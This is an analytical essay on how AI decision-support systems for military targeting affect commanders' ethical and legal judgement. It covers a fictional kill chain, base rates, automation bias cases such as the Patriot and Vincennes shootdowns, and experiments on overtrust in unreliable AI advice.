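# How AI-generated battlefield intelligence affects commanders' ethical judgement

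## What AI systems tell commanders and what commanders must still judge

An AI decision-support system analyses intelligence and offers information, options or target nominations to people, who make the decision. A target nomination is a proposal to consider a particular person, building or vehicle for attack. Armed forces have used computers in targeting for decades, but older programs mostly applied fixed rules, such as a formula for calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. Israel has used Gospel to nominate buildings and Lavender to nominate people for attack in Gaza. *Beyond Targeting*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites media reports that the Maven Smart System helped US forces keep up their pace of targeting in the campaign against Iran.

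AI decision-support systems normally keep a human in the loop, meaning that no attack goes ahead until a person approves it. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, select and attack targets by themselves once someone has switched them on. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only recommends, as IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* points out. According to Blanchard and Bruun's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The outcome therefore depends heavily on that person's judgement, and it matters what the software has already done by the time they look at the screen.

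### What the software does

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort the systems by function. Some describe a situation by collecting and organising data, for instance by picking out vehicles in hours of drone footage. Others make predictions. Skynet, a US National Security Agency program, reportedly scored mobile phone users in Pakistan by how closely their calls and travel resembled those of couriers for terrorist groups. A third group recommends actions, such as attacking a particular target first or using a particular weapon. One product can do all three, and the outputs look much alike on a screen even though a recommendation contains far more assumptions than a description.

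*Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) reproduces an example of the prescriptive kind, a demonstration by the US company Palantir. The software offers an officer three ways to hit a target: an F-16 in 18 minutes, rocket artillery in 7 minutes, or a ground team with anti-tank missiles in 2 hours 15 minutes. It also lists each option's weapons, distance from the target and required personnel, but no field covers civilians near the target. The officer can ask about them, but the initial on-screen comparison favours speed.

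Armies describe targeting as a cycle. In the condensed version that Blanchard and Bruun use, commanders set goals, staff identify targets and choose the means of attack, forces carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. In practice, the phases overlap and repeat. AI is reportedly used in every phase except goal-setting, where its use is still mostly an aspiration. Deliberate targeting covers targets that staff have planned for and approved in advance, while dynamic targeting covers those that emerge too late for that, so the same legal duties apply with less information and less time to check it.

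### One target, from phone signal to approval

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, produced by the monitoring group Airwars with the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional man called Christo through an AI targeting process. The story is meant to show how AI targeting goes wrong, so its short deadlines and skipped checks are illustrations and don't show how common such failures are. It is still useful for seeing who does what.

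The story begins when algorithms compare satellite images of a town and flag twelve sites with unusual activity, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The army draws a "geofence" around the building, so that software logs every phone that enters. When someone brings a phone inside and it sends a text, the software intercepts and translates the message. The translation contains the words "launching soon", which triggers an emergency procedure. The analyst on duty can see the original but cannot read the dialect, and the translator is away. So far, the AI has supplied an anomaly, a location and a translation. A person has decided that the site is worth watching and has accepted the translation because there is no alternative.

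Registration records then link the phone to Christo, who is 30. A scoring model rates how likely each resident is to belong to the opposing army, on a scale from 1 to 10. Christo gets a seven, and the system classes everyone at seven or above as a member. A person chose that threshold, probably months earlier and far from this analyst's desk. A lower threshold would flag more fighters but also more civilians. Blanchard and Bruun note that these systems can shift such targeting decisions back to the design and development stage.

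The analyst now has three minutes to confirm or reject the rating. The evidence includes four social media posts, six phone calls to members of the opposing army, and three trips past one of its bases. About 30% of Christo's Facebook connections belong to that army. This evidence could describe a fighter, a fighter's brother, or a man who delivers bread to the base. The analyst runs short of time and confirms the rating after looking at only part of the evidence. Command approves the nomination and sends a drone. Image recognition then identifies trucks, crates and four people, labelling the people "military-aged males" based on their size and gait. Such labels can be wrong in predictable ways. Anna Rosalie Greipl warns in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that software trained on data that included few disabled people may flag a civilian as a threat because they walk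 differently or use an assistive device.

Before a strike, an ordinary targeting procedure also requires a legal adviser to consider whether the attack would be lawful and staff to prepare a collateral damage estimate, which forecasts the civilian harm the strike would cause. AI may help with the estimate by mapping nearby homes, power lines and hospitals, or by modelling the effects of different munitions. People choose the weapon, angle and time of the attack, and decide which harms the estimate should cover. Trabucco and Larsen stress that human legal advisers still review proportionality and precautions, and that a commander, often with a targeting board, authorises the attack.

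The commander can approve the strike, refuse it, or order more surveillance. But by then everyone has already made up their mind about much of the case. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90% of targeting work. In Christo's case, the commander receives a report that an enemy fighter is loading weapons. The report may no longer show that this claim rests on an unchecked translation, a threshold and a guess based on gait.

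### The legal duties and the reasonable commander

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, places three main duties on anyone who plans or decides on an attack. Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, which is one reason a person's status can be hard to establish. Precautions in attack means doing what is feasible to verify a target and to spare civilians, both before and during the attack. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. In Christo's case, distinction depends on whether he and the four people at the trucks are fighters. Precautions might require waking the translator or waiting until the trucks are on an empty road. Proportionality matters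 if they are fighters and a strike would still kill people in the house next door.

Commanders can meet these duties and still turn out to be wrong, because the law judges them on what they could reasonably conclude from the information they had at the time. Trabucco and Larsen trace the idea to the Nuremberg trial of General Lothar Rendulic, whose retreating troops devastated northern Norway in 1944 in anticipation of a Soviet advance. The advance did not come as he had expected, but the tribunal held that the destruction was not criminal given his honest judgement of what he knew. In 2003, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia made the test more objective in the case of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. It asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the same circumstances, "making reasonable use of the information available to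 him or her", could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

The words "reasonable use" matter a good deal when a machine supplies the information. Good faith alone will not help a commander who ignored a warning, and a system's known error rate is presumably such a warning. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed*, on US Army artillery, argues that good faith now covers how a commander processed and prioritised the information as well as what information there was, and that commanders must therefore learn how their systems work. Trabucco and Larsen go further and argue that a commander who has reasonable doubt about a system's reliability must stop using it. This reading is sensible but hard to apply, because many of these systems cannot show how they reached a conclusion, and a commander may therefore never come to doubt one that is unreliable.

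### What a probability settles and what it leaves open

Some of the questions in Christo's case are factual: who is carrying the phone, what the message said, what is in the crates, how many people are in the next house, and how far the blast would reach. An AI system can give a commander good or bad information about each of them. In an essay in the journal *Existenz*, Chapa argues that military institutions have a moral obligation, whenever possible, to improve a commander's ability to predict the goods and harms of an attack. On that view, rejecting a tool that actually forecasts civilian harm better would be a moral failing.

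Other questions require weighing values, such as how many expected civilian deaths a given military gain can justify, how much danger soldiers should accept to spare bystanders, and how much certainty is enough. No amount of sensor data can answer them. In an article summarised in the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments in military* (2023), Taylor Woodcock similarly concludes that the systems currently lack the capacity for the contextual and value-laden judgements that the legal rule of proportionality requires. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) warns that people who rely too heavily on computational models may stop making these judgements themselves.

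An invented example shows how much factual information an AI system can give a commander. Suppose a system scans 10,000 people in a city, 2% of whom are fighters. It correctly flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of the civilians.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Civilians | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Of the 670 people whom the system flags, 180 are fighters, which is about 27%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the head count:

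P(fighter | flag) = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 0.27

The system sorts 9,490 of the 10,000 people correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. But nearly three quarters of the people it flags are civilians, because civilians so outnumber fighters that the small percentage wrongly flagged is still more people than all the fighters correctly flagged. The result depends heavily on the share of fighters among the people scanned, known as the base rate. If that share were 20%, and the error rates stayed the same, about 82% of the people flagged would be fighters. In a real war nobody knows the base rate with much confidence, and it changes from one district to the next.

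The example also shows that the value of human review depends on independent evidence. Suppose an analyst checks all 670 flagged people against a separate source, with the same error rates as the machine but with errors unrelated to the machine's. About 162 fighters and 25 civilians would remain, so 87% of the confirmed targets would be fighters. If the analyst approves everyone, the figure stays at 27%. It also stays close to 27% if the analyst rereads the same phone records and the same machine translation, because whatever misled the software is likely to mislead the analyst too.

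Suppose the 27% is exactly right and the commander knows it. Attacking a person the system has flagged can then be treated as a bet, where B is the value of stopping a fighter and C is the wrong of killing a civilian. Striking on the flag alone can be expected to do more good than harm only if 0.27 × B is greater than 0.73 × C, which means that killing a civilian must be less than about 37% as bad as letting a fighter go. Few people would accept this. If the probability were 90%, killing a civilian would have to be less than nine times as bad, and people will disagree about whether it is. Even an exact probability does not determine the ratio of C to B, which requires a separate judgement.

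Even this bet gives the arithmetic too much weight. Distinction does not let a commander trade dead civilians against dead fighters across a batch of targets. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out these duties, says that in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian, and it gives no percentage at which doubt ends. The bet also leaves out the option of waiting, which is often the best one and which the duty of precautions may require. And the 27% describes everyone flagged, not what this man is doing tonight or who is standing next to him. If he is certainly a fighter but is asleep in a building with eleven other people, the commander still faces the hardest question, which is whether to strike given the danger to them.

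A targeting decision can therefore be ethically ambiguous for different reasons, and better information helps with only some of them. The target's identity may be uncertain, as Christo's is. It may be uncertain whether civilians are present, because a drone's camera can show a roof but not the people under it. Or the facts may be clear while the values conflict, as when a strike would stop a rocket attack on one town and kill a family in another. More data can reduce the first two uncertainties. A more accurate system only makes the conflict between values clearer, although a tired officer looking at a number on a screen may be tempted to treat that conflict as resolved.

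### Too much trust and too little

How an approver uses a machine's advice depends on how much they trust it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) separate two forms in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, like an analyst who confirms an incorrect flag. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, like a commander who does not ask about civilians in a building because the software has marked none there. Errors of omission get less attention but may be just as deadly in targeting.

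The standard military example of commission predates today's AI. On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both crew. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic identification query, got no reply, and fired. They had about one minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado would probably have been reclassified as its flight path changed.

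The excess of trust in the machine lay mostly in the doctrine and training behind its operators. The British inquiry listed many contributory factors. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification mode, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its operators could not see the wider air picture and had little evidence against the machine. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports US Central Command's conclusion that they had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, the force's orders on when its members may open fire. There was also a base-rate mistake in the classification criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. In a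 sky full of coalition aircraft, a track that fitted such broad criteria had a fair chance of being friendly.

The second shootdown came after commanders had tried to restore more human judgement to firing decisions. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a memoir and analysis by the engineering psychologist who led the US Army's follow-up work, describes how units kept their launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, and did not realise that this order amounted to approval to fire. The subordinate batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready, and the missile's own seeker found a US Navy F-18. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately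 trained crew is in effect fully automated.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject or discount a machine's advice even when it is at least as reliable as the alternative. An officer who dismisses an accurate warning that children are in a building because last week's warning was false may be showing it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) summarises earlier research as finding that people grow more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes of a decision rise. If so, people should defer less to algorithms in life-and-death decisions than in routine ones. But time pressure, which is just as typical of targeting as high stakes, seems to increase deference.

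The USS Vincennes is often cited as a case of people misreading a machine that was right. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser, which had the automated Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on a commercial airway over the Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, and the Secretary of Defense approved its findings, with some modifications, in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, Fogarty found that the crew had misinterpreted the Aegis data. They believed the airliner was fast and descending, when it was flying slowly and climbing. The ship was fighting Iranian patrol boats at the time, and the report cited stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data".

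People have drawn different lessons from the shootdown. The computer's readings were found to be correct, which fits badly with popular accounts that sometimes present the event as sailors deferring to a computer. Kahn and colleagues' 2024 study discusses it as a case of bias against automation, in a navy that had trained its crews to prefer human judgement. That is closer, but algorithm aversion means discounting advice one has understood, and the crew seem to have misread theirs. The phrase "unconscious distortion" suggests that they saw an attack because they expected one. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, a later study of the shootdown, notes that several inquiries have tried to identify the factors responsible. The safest conclusion is that accurate output does not protect anyone if the person using it misreads it under pressure.

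Calibrated trust, which avoids both errors, means relying on a system only as much as its reliability justifies. This is hard to achieve because a system's reliability depends on the setting. Hawley recounts that Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would have been hostile. The same logic was brittle at lower altitudes, among airliners and friendly jets. The Army then used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 and carried the confidence it gained there into the crowded airspace of 2003. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) notes that the spread of AI decision support has raised fears of both over-reliance and premature distrust. A commander with calibrated trust would treat a flag that is right 27% of the time as a reason to look harder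 at someone, but not nearly enough reason to fire.

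## Simulated shooting decisions with unreliable AI advice

Advice that is right only half the time on a question with two possible answers is worthless, and a person with calibrated trust would ignore it. Two research groups have given people advice of roughly this quality and asked them to decide whether to fire. American civilians mostly followed it, while Australian officer cadets showed no measurable sign of doing so. Both experiments concern distinction, not proportionality, so the results bear much more on a commander's factual judgements than on their value judgements.

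### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues first ran this task with civilians in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), testing 135 American undergraduates in a laboratory and then 423 adults online. Participants played the operator of a drone that visits 12 sites. At each site they saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, with no gap between them. Four carried a tick, which meant enemies, and four carried a tilde, which meant civilian allies. One of the eight then reappeared without its symbol and stayed on the screen for as long as the participant liked.

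The participant had to remember which symbol had appeared on the photograph, answer "enemy" or "ally", and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot then agreed or disagreed. The participant answered and rated their confidence again, then fired a missile or withdrew. Participants never learned whether their answers were right.

To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. They also explained that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire at anyone was not a safe choice. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. In fact, it could not process the images, and it disagreed with participants in half the trials regardless of the right answer.

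| | Students in the laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed their answer after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Fired or withdrew against their own first answer after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

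The bottom row matters most for targeting. In more than 60% of disagreements, participants either fired on a site they had first called civilian or withdrew from one they had first called hostile. Somewhat reassuringly, they gave up an "ally" answer less readily than an "enemy" one. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be somewhat better at resisting bad advice to harm than bad advice to hold back.

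The drop in accuracy applies only to the trials in which the robot disagreed. People almost never changed their minds when it agreed, so accuracy over the whole task fell by roughly 9 percentage points for the students and 12 for the online group. If the students had changed 58.3% of their answers in the disagreement trials regardless of whether they were right, their final accuracy in those trials would have been 0.721 × 0.417 + 0.279 × 0.583, or about 46%. They scored 53.8% because they gave way more often when their first answer was wrong. The same calculation for the online group gives about 45%, but they scored 41.3%. The paper's regression finds that people in both groups were more likely to reverse a wrong answer than a right one, but this evidently did little to preserve the online group's accuracy.

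The robot's advice also affected participants' confidence. When it agreed with them, confidence rose by about 16 points in both groups, although its agreement contained no information. When it disagreed and they kept their answer, confidence fell by 8 or 9 points. Participants who kept their answer had been more confident to begin with. Among the students, they started at 66 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed their answer. The students who changed their answer finished at 48, so they deferred without being convinced. For an approver, the false confirmation may be the bigger problem, since someone who feels more confident has less reason to order another look.

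The machine's physical presence and humanlike form made little difference to its influence. In the laboratory, a life-sized robot with a moving face, arms and hands influenced one group of students as much as the same figure projected on a screen influenced another. Online, people changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated version of this robot, 68.9% with a talking machine that had no human form, and 65.1% with a machine that gave its verdicts in a text box. In both experiments, people who thought the robot was more intelligent tended to defer to it more. On a five-point scale, online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 and their own 2.85.

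Given that belief, their behavior was not obviously unreasonable. Someone who thinks a partner is more accurate than they are should switch whenever the two disagree. Their mistake was the belief itself, which they had little chance to correct. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have agreed with a typical student in about 8 of the 12 trials, and the random one agreed in 6, a difference that is hard to notice. The experiment measures how much people trust an untested machine that a research team has introduced as a partner. This is still useful to know because a staff officer may also encounter a new targeting system with little more than someone else's assurance that it works.

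The study has two larger limits. It did not include a human adviser who disagreed at random, so we cannot tell whether a machine sways people more than a person would. Holbrook and colleagues also say that their task does not resemble real military threat detection and was not particularly stressful, and that later work should use people with relevant expertise.

### Cadets watching labelled video

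The Australian experiments used people who had some of that expertise but were still in training. They grew out of a 2023 pilot at the Australian Defence Force Academy in Canberra. *The Ethics of Vision AI on the Battlefield* (Molloy, Huybers and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan for role-players to act out scenes involving weapons and protected symbols in front of a camera on a disabled remote weapon. An operator would decide whether to press an inactive firing button. The software, a commercial product called Athena AI, draws boxes around objects on a screen and names them, including things the law protects, such as a red cross.

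*Gunning for an edge* (McLaughlin, 2023) reports that participants worked without the AI on the second day of the exercise and with it on the third. If the same cadets took part on both days, practice alone could explain any improvement. The pilot suggested that labels somewhat influenced moral decisions, and the team recommended a more controlled test.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of simulated shooting decisions with unreliable AI advice, which a University of New South Wales team ran in August and September 2024. The team wanted to address a gap in the ethical debate. Optimists expect AI labels to reduce mistakes, while pessimists expect over-reliance and eventually moral deskilling, the loss of ethical judgement through lack of practice. Both assume that soldiers will pay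 attention to the labels, as *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) points out.

The 81 cadets each watched 12 of 24 filmed scenes, each about 20 seconds long. They played a gunner with a remote weapon, 500 metres from a checkpoint, covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Armed civilians also moved through the area, so carrying a weapon did not by itself make someone an enemy. Cadets could fire only if they had positively identified hostile intent. In one series of scenes, a person in military or civilian clothing came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Each combination appeared with a correct label, an incorrect label and no label. The researchers added the labels themselves to imitate Athena AI, so they controlled which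 ones were wrong.

The researchers defined the right decision as shooting the person with the rifle or gun and sparing the person with the camera or phone. The first 54 cadets saw clear video, and their results showed no effect of the labels. The researchers suspected the footage was too easy to interpret, so they darkened and blurred it and recruited another 27 cadets.

They analysed the decisions with logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a scene changes the chance of a correct decision, p. The model works with the log-odds of p and adds up a contribution from each feature:

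ln(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + b₁ × object + b₂ × clothing + label terms

The object is coded as −1 for a rifle and +1 for a camera, so switching from a rifle to a camera changes the log-odds of a correct decision by twice the coefficient. With clear video the coefficient was −1.72, so the switch lowers the log-odds by 3.44, which divides the odds by about 31. For a person in military clothing with an incorrect label, the chance of a correct decision falls from 94% with the rifle to 32% with the camera. The full results are below, with standard errors (a measure of each estimate's uncertainty) in brackets. A positive coefficient means more correct decisions.

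| | Rifle or camera, clear (54 cadets) | Rifle or camera, blurred (27 cadets) | Gun or phone, clear (54 cadets) | Gun or phone, blurred (27 cadets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera or phone | −1.72 (0.18) | −1.67 (0.22) | −0.29 (0.25) | −1.06 (0.39) |
| Civilian clothing | −0.27 (0.15) | 0.02 (0.21) | | |
| Male | | | 0.55 (0.27) | 0.82 (0.34) |
| Correct label | 0.00 (0.21) | 0.14 (0.30) | 0.44 (0.39) | −0.27 (0.40) |
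| No label | 0.14 (0.21) | −0.55 (0.31) | −0.15 (0.34) | 0.29 (0.43) |

The result that stands out is that most cadets shot the person with the camera. In blurred video, the estimated chance of sparing that person was 20%. The camera had a long lens, and the Australian Army Research Centre's *Promotion of OP 40* tentatively concludes that cadets mistook it for the rifle they had seen in other clips. Before the main experiment, Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken had told McLaughlin that soldiers would have to cope with an AI that calls a camera with a big lens a gun. In the experiment, the cadets made this mistake themselves, and labels that correctly identified the object did not noticeably stop them.

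The cadets appear to have been too quick to fire, although Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe them as hesitant to pull the trigger. According to the paper, cadets with clear video were correct 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. These figures can't be right as described, because in the model about a third of decisions were correct for the camera and more than 90% for the rifle. They do make sense if 96.1% of the decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of the decisions to shoot were correct. On that reading, nearly a third of the shots hit someone harmless.

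### How large an effect the labels could have had

None of the label coefficients is statistically significant, but a small study can easily miss a real effect. Each column of results is based on only 54 or 27 of the 81 cadets, with six decisions from each.

The rifle and camera scenes in clear video give the most precise estimate, a coefficient of 0.00 for a correct label with a standard error of 0.21. Doubling both, as with the camera, gives a difference between incorrect and correct labels of 0, with a standard error of 0.42 and a 95% confidence interval of −0.82 to 0.82. Having three label conditions complicates the coding, but a stricter calculation only raises the upper end to about 0.85. For a cadet with a 32% chance of sparing the person with the camera, a gain of 0.82 would raise that chance to about 52%. The data therefore don't rule out a practically important effect, in which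 correct labels save one such person in five.

An effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error for a study to have the usual 80% chance of detecting it. Here that is roughly 1.2 in log-odds, which would raise the chance of sparing the person with the camera from 32% to 61%. The blurred scenes provide even less information because half as many cadets saw them.

The only hint that labels mattered comes from the blurred rifle and camera scenes, where cadets without labels did worse than average (coefficient −0.55, standard error 0.31). That coefficient is about 1.8 standard errors from zero, but the usual two-sided test requires 1.96 for significance at the 5% level. The clothing coefficient in the clear scenes has practically the same ratio, so it also falls short, although Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues mark it as significant at that level.

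By the paper's calculation, removing an incorrect label lowers the chance of correctly shooting the person with the rifle from 87% to 70%. It would be odd for a wrong label to be better than none, unless any label helps by drawing attention to the object. The table has eight label coefficients, so one of this size could well be due to chance. But it appears in the condition where labels were most likely to matter, and 27 cadets are too few to tell whether the effect is real.

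The simple percentages show no pattern either. When the video was clear, cadets decided correctly 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with no labels and 75.9% with incorrect labels. When it was blurred, they did best with incorrect labels, deciding correctly 72.2% of the time, compared with 69.4% with correct labels and 66.7% with none.

Even so, this null result is strong enough to conflict with the American one. If the students in the laboratory gave way to the robot equally often whether their first judgement was right or wrong, they would have ended up correct about 88% of the time when the robot was right and about 30% when it was wrong, a difference of about 2.8 in log-odds. The upper ends of the four Australian intervals, calculated in the same way, are about 0.8, 1.5, 2.4 and 1.0. The Australian study could have missed a moderate effect of the labels, but not one as large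 as the robot's, so something other than sample size must explain the disagreement between the two studies.

### Why the results might differ

The two experiments differ in so many ways that neither can isolate a cause. Each explanation has to be checked against the available evidence from both studies and some from other work.

Dobos and colleagues favour the explanation that people prefer what they can see for themselves to second-hand information. They link this preference to familiarity bias, because people have relied on their eyes all their lives and may continue to do so even when they think a new tool is probably accurate. A cadet could look at the object while deciding, whereas the American participants had to remember a symbol that had been on the screen for 0.65 seconds and that they could not see again by looking at the photograph.

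*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) summarises an older experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs and then saw a machine's answer. They kept their own answers even though the machine was more accurate, which suggests that preferring one's own judgement isn't always wise.

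The cadets' choices show no greater reliance on the labels when the video was blurred, which suggests that visibility alone does not explain how much they relied on them. Yet the cadets reported being influenced more. When the labels were incorrect, 34.2% of responses in the clear round reported a negative influence on the decision, compared with 45.2% in the blurred round. Love and colleagues cite several studies that found a similar mismatch between people's reported trust in a machine and their actual use of it.

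How confident people feel may explain their reliance on AI advice better than how clearly they can see. Blurring the video cut the share of correct decisions from 77.6% to 69.4%, yet Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that cadets who saw blurred video were more confident than the others, and that cadets stayed highly confident even when they were wrong. The American participants started with confidence of about 55 out of 100, and those who resisted the robot were the more confident ones. If this explanation is right, people consult a machine when they feel unsure, whether or not they are likely to be wrong. It fits both studies better than the alternatives, but it remains a guess because the researchers measured confidence and did not control it.

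The researchers' warning to the cadets that labels could be incorrect is a less convincing explanation, at least by itself. Dobos and colleagues think it may have led some cadets to disregard the labels altogether, but the American robot also introduced itself as fallible, and people followed it anyway. Unlike the Americans, the cadets could catch the machine making a mistake, and many reported that they stopped trusting the labels after the first error they noticed.

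Love and colleagues tested this kind of learning directly. Their 89 participants estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a display, saw a machine's estimate, and gave a second answer. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the machine:

weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) / (machine's estimate − first answer)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the machine's estimate, and 1 means that they adopted it. Participants saw the true proportions after every trial. The average weight was 0.57 while the machine was accurate. It fell to 0.32 when the researchers made the machine unreliable, and recovered only to 0.46 after they restored its accuracy. Participants still gave the first bad estimate a weight of about 0.50, so odd-looking advice did little to put them off until feedback showed that it was wrong.

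The American participants never got past that stage, because nobody told them when the robot was wrong. An officer approving strikes from a headquarters may not get much further. Holbrook and colleagues note that the record of results can be biased, for instance when a force counts everyone it kills as a combatant unless someone proves otherwise. A system judged against such a record would seem more accurate than it was.

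The participants also differed in training. The cadets knew shooting scenarios from their exercises, and 40 of the 81 had taken a course in military ethics, but only ten had operated a remote weapon and four had combat experience. Neither study included both military participants and civilians, so they cannot show what training contributed. A separate experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did compare cadets with civilians of similar age and education. The rules differed too. The cadets had an order to hold fire unless they were sure of hostile intent, whereas the Americans believed that holding fire, like shooting, could kill civilians.

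The advice also differed in form. The robot waited until a person had answered, contradicted them, and gave them a chance to change their mind. A label was just on the screen, and a cadet could ignore it without deciding to. The robot's voice and face probably don't explain much of the difference, since the text box changed people's answers nearly as often as the humanlike robot, but open disagreement might. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that making people deliberate before they see an AI's recommendation could reduce overtrust. But their participants had already given an answer and still reversed it in most disagreements, so recording a first opinion is unlikely to protect people enough if they hold it weakly.

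Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that later experiments use harder scenes, time limits, and labels that are right about 80% of the time. The last change is probably the most useful. Half of the labels in their scenes were wrong, so cadets who ignored them were doing what calibrated trust requires, and their behaviour is little guide to how they would treat a good system. A cadet who correctly spares the person with the camera only a third of the time would make a deadly mistake by trusting the AI too little if they ignored a label that is right 80% of the time.

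## American officers and cadets: the AI they trust and the advice they follow

Surveys of senior American officers and an experiment at West Point suggest that people's general attitudes to AI are a poor guide to whether they will follow its bad advice. Officers who approve strikes usually have an opinion about targeting software before they first use it, and the surveys recorded such opinions. The experiment recorded what cadets did when a machine contradicted them.

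### What officers want from military AI

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The US military draws its generals and admirals from such officers. Most respondents were between 36 and 55. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Lushenko says the sample was nearly 100 officers, who gave more than 800 ratings. This convenience sample does not represent American officers in general.

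The survey used a conjoint design, in which a researcher describes something by its features and varies them all randomly at the same time. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army uses in a large war against a peer adversary, and rated each from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). The descriptions varied in nine features: where the technology operates, its purpose, its precision, how much control a human keeps, how many civilians die, how many soldiers it saves, how much it helps the mission, who regulates it, and which other country has it.

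Because a computer draws every feature at random, the descriptions with maximum precision have, on average, the same mix of other features as those with moderate precision. The effect of precision is then a difference between two averages:

effect = mean trust with maximum precision − mean trust with moderate precision = 0.70 − 0.59 = 0.11

Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.11 equals 0.44 points on the original scale. The effects are changes in the average rating, although the article calls them changes in the probability of trust. The main effects are below.

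| Change in the description | Effect on trust (0 to 1) | In points on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 | +0.28 |
| Protection instead of strikes | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| Most civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 | −1.24 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 | +0.20 |
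| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 | +0.36 |

All of these effects are statistically significant at the 5% level except the one for protection. Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, but this doesn't prove that officers care nearly three times as much about civilian lives as about precision, because a feature that varies over a wider range usually has a larger effect. Civilian deaths ranged from almost none to more than a thousand, while the lowest level of precision was still "moderate".

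The deadliest technologies still averaged 0.47, or about 2.9 out of 5, just below neutral. Perhaps the officers understood trust in different ways. Those who took it to mean approval had a strong reason to lower their ratings. But Lushenko defines trust in terms of whether a technology will reliably perform as expected, and officers who understood it that way had little reason to do so, because a weapon can perform as expected and still kill a thousand civilians.

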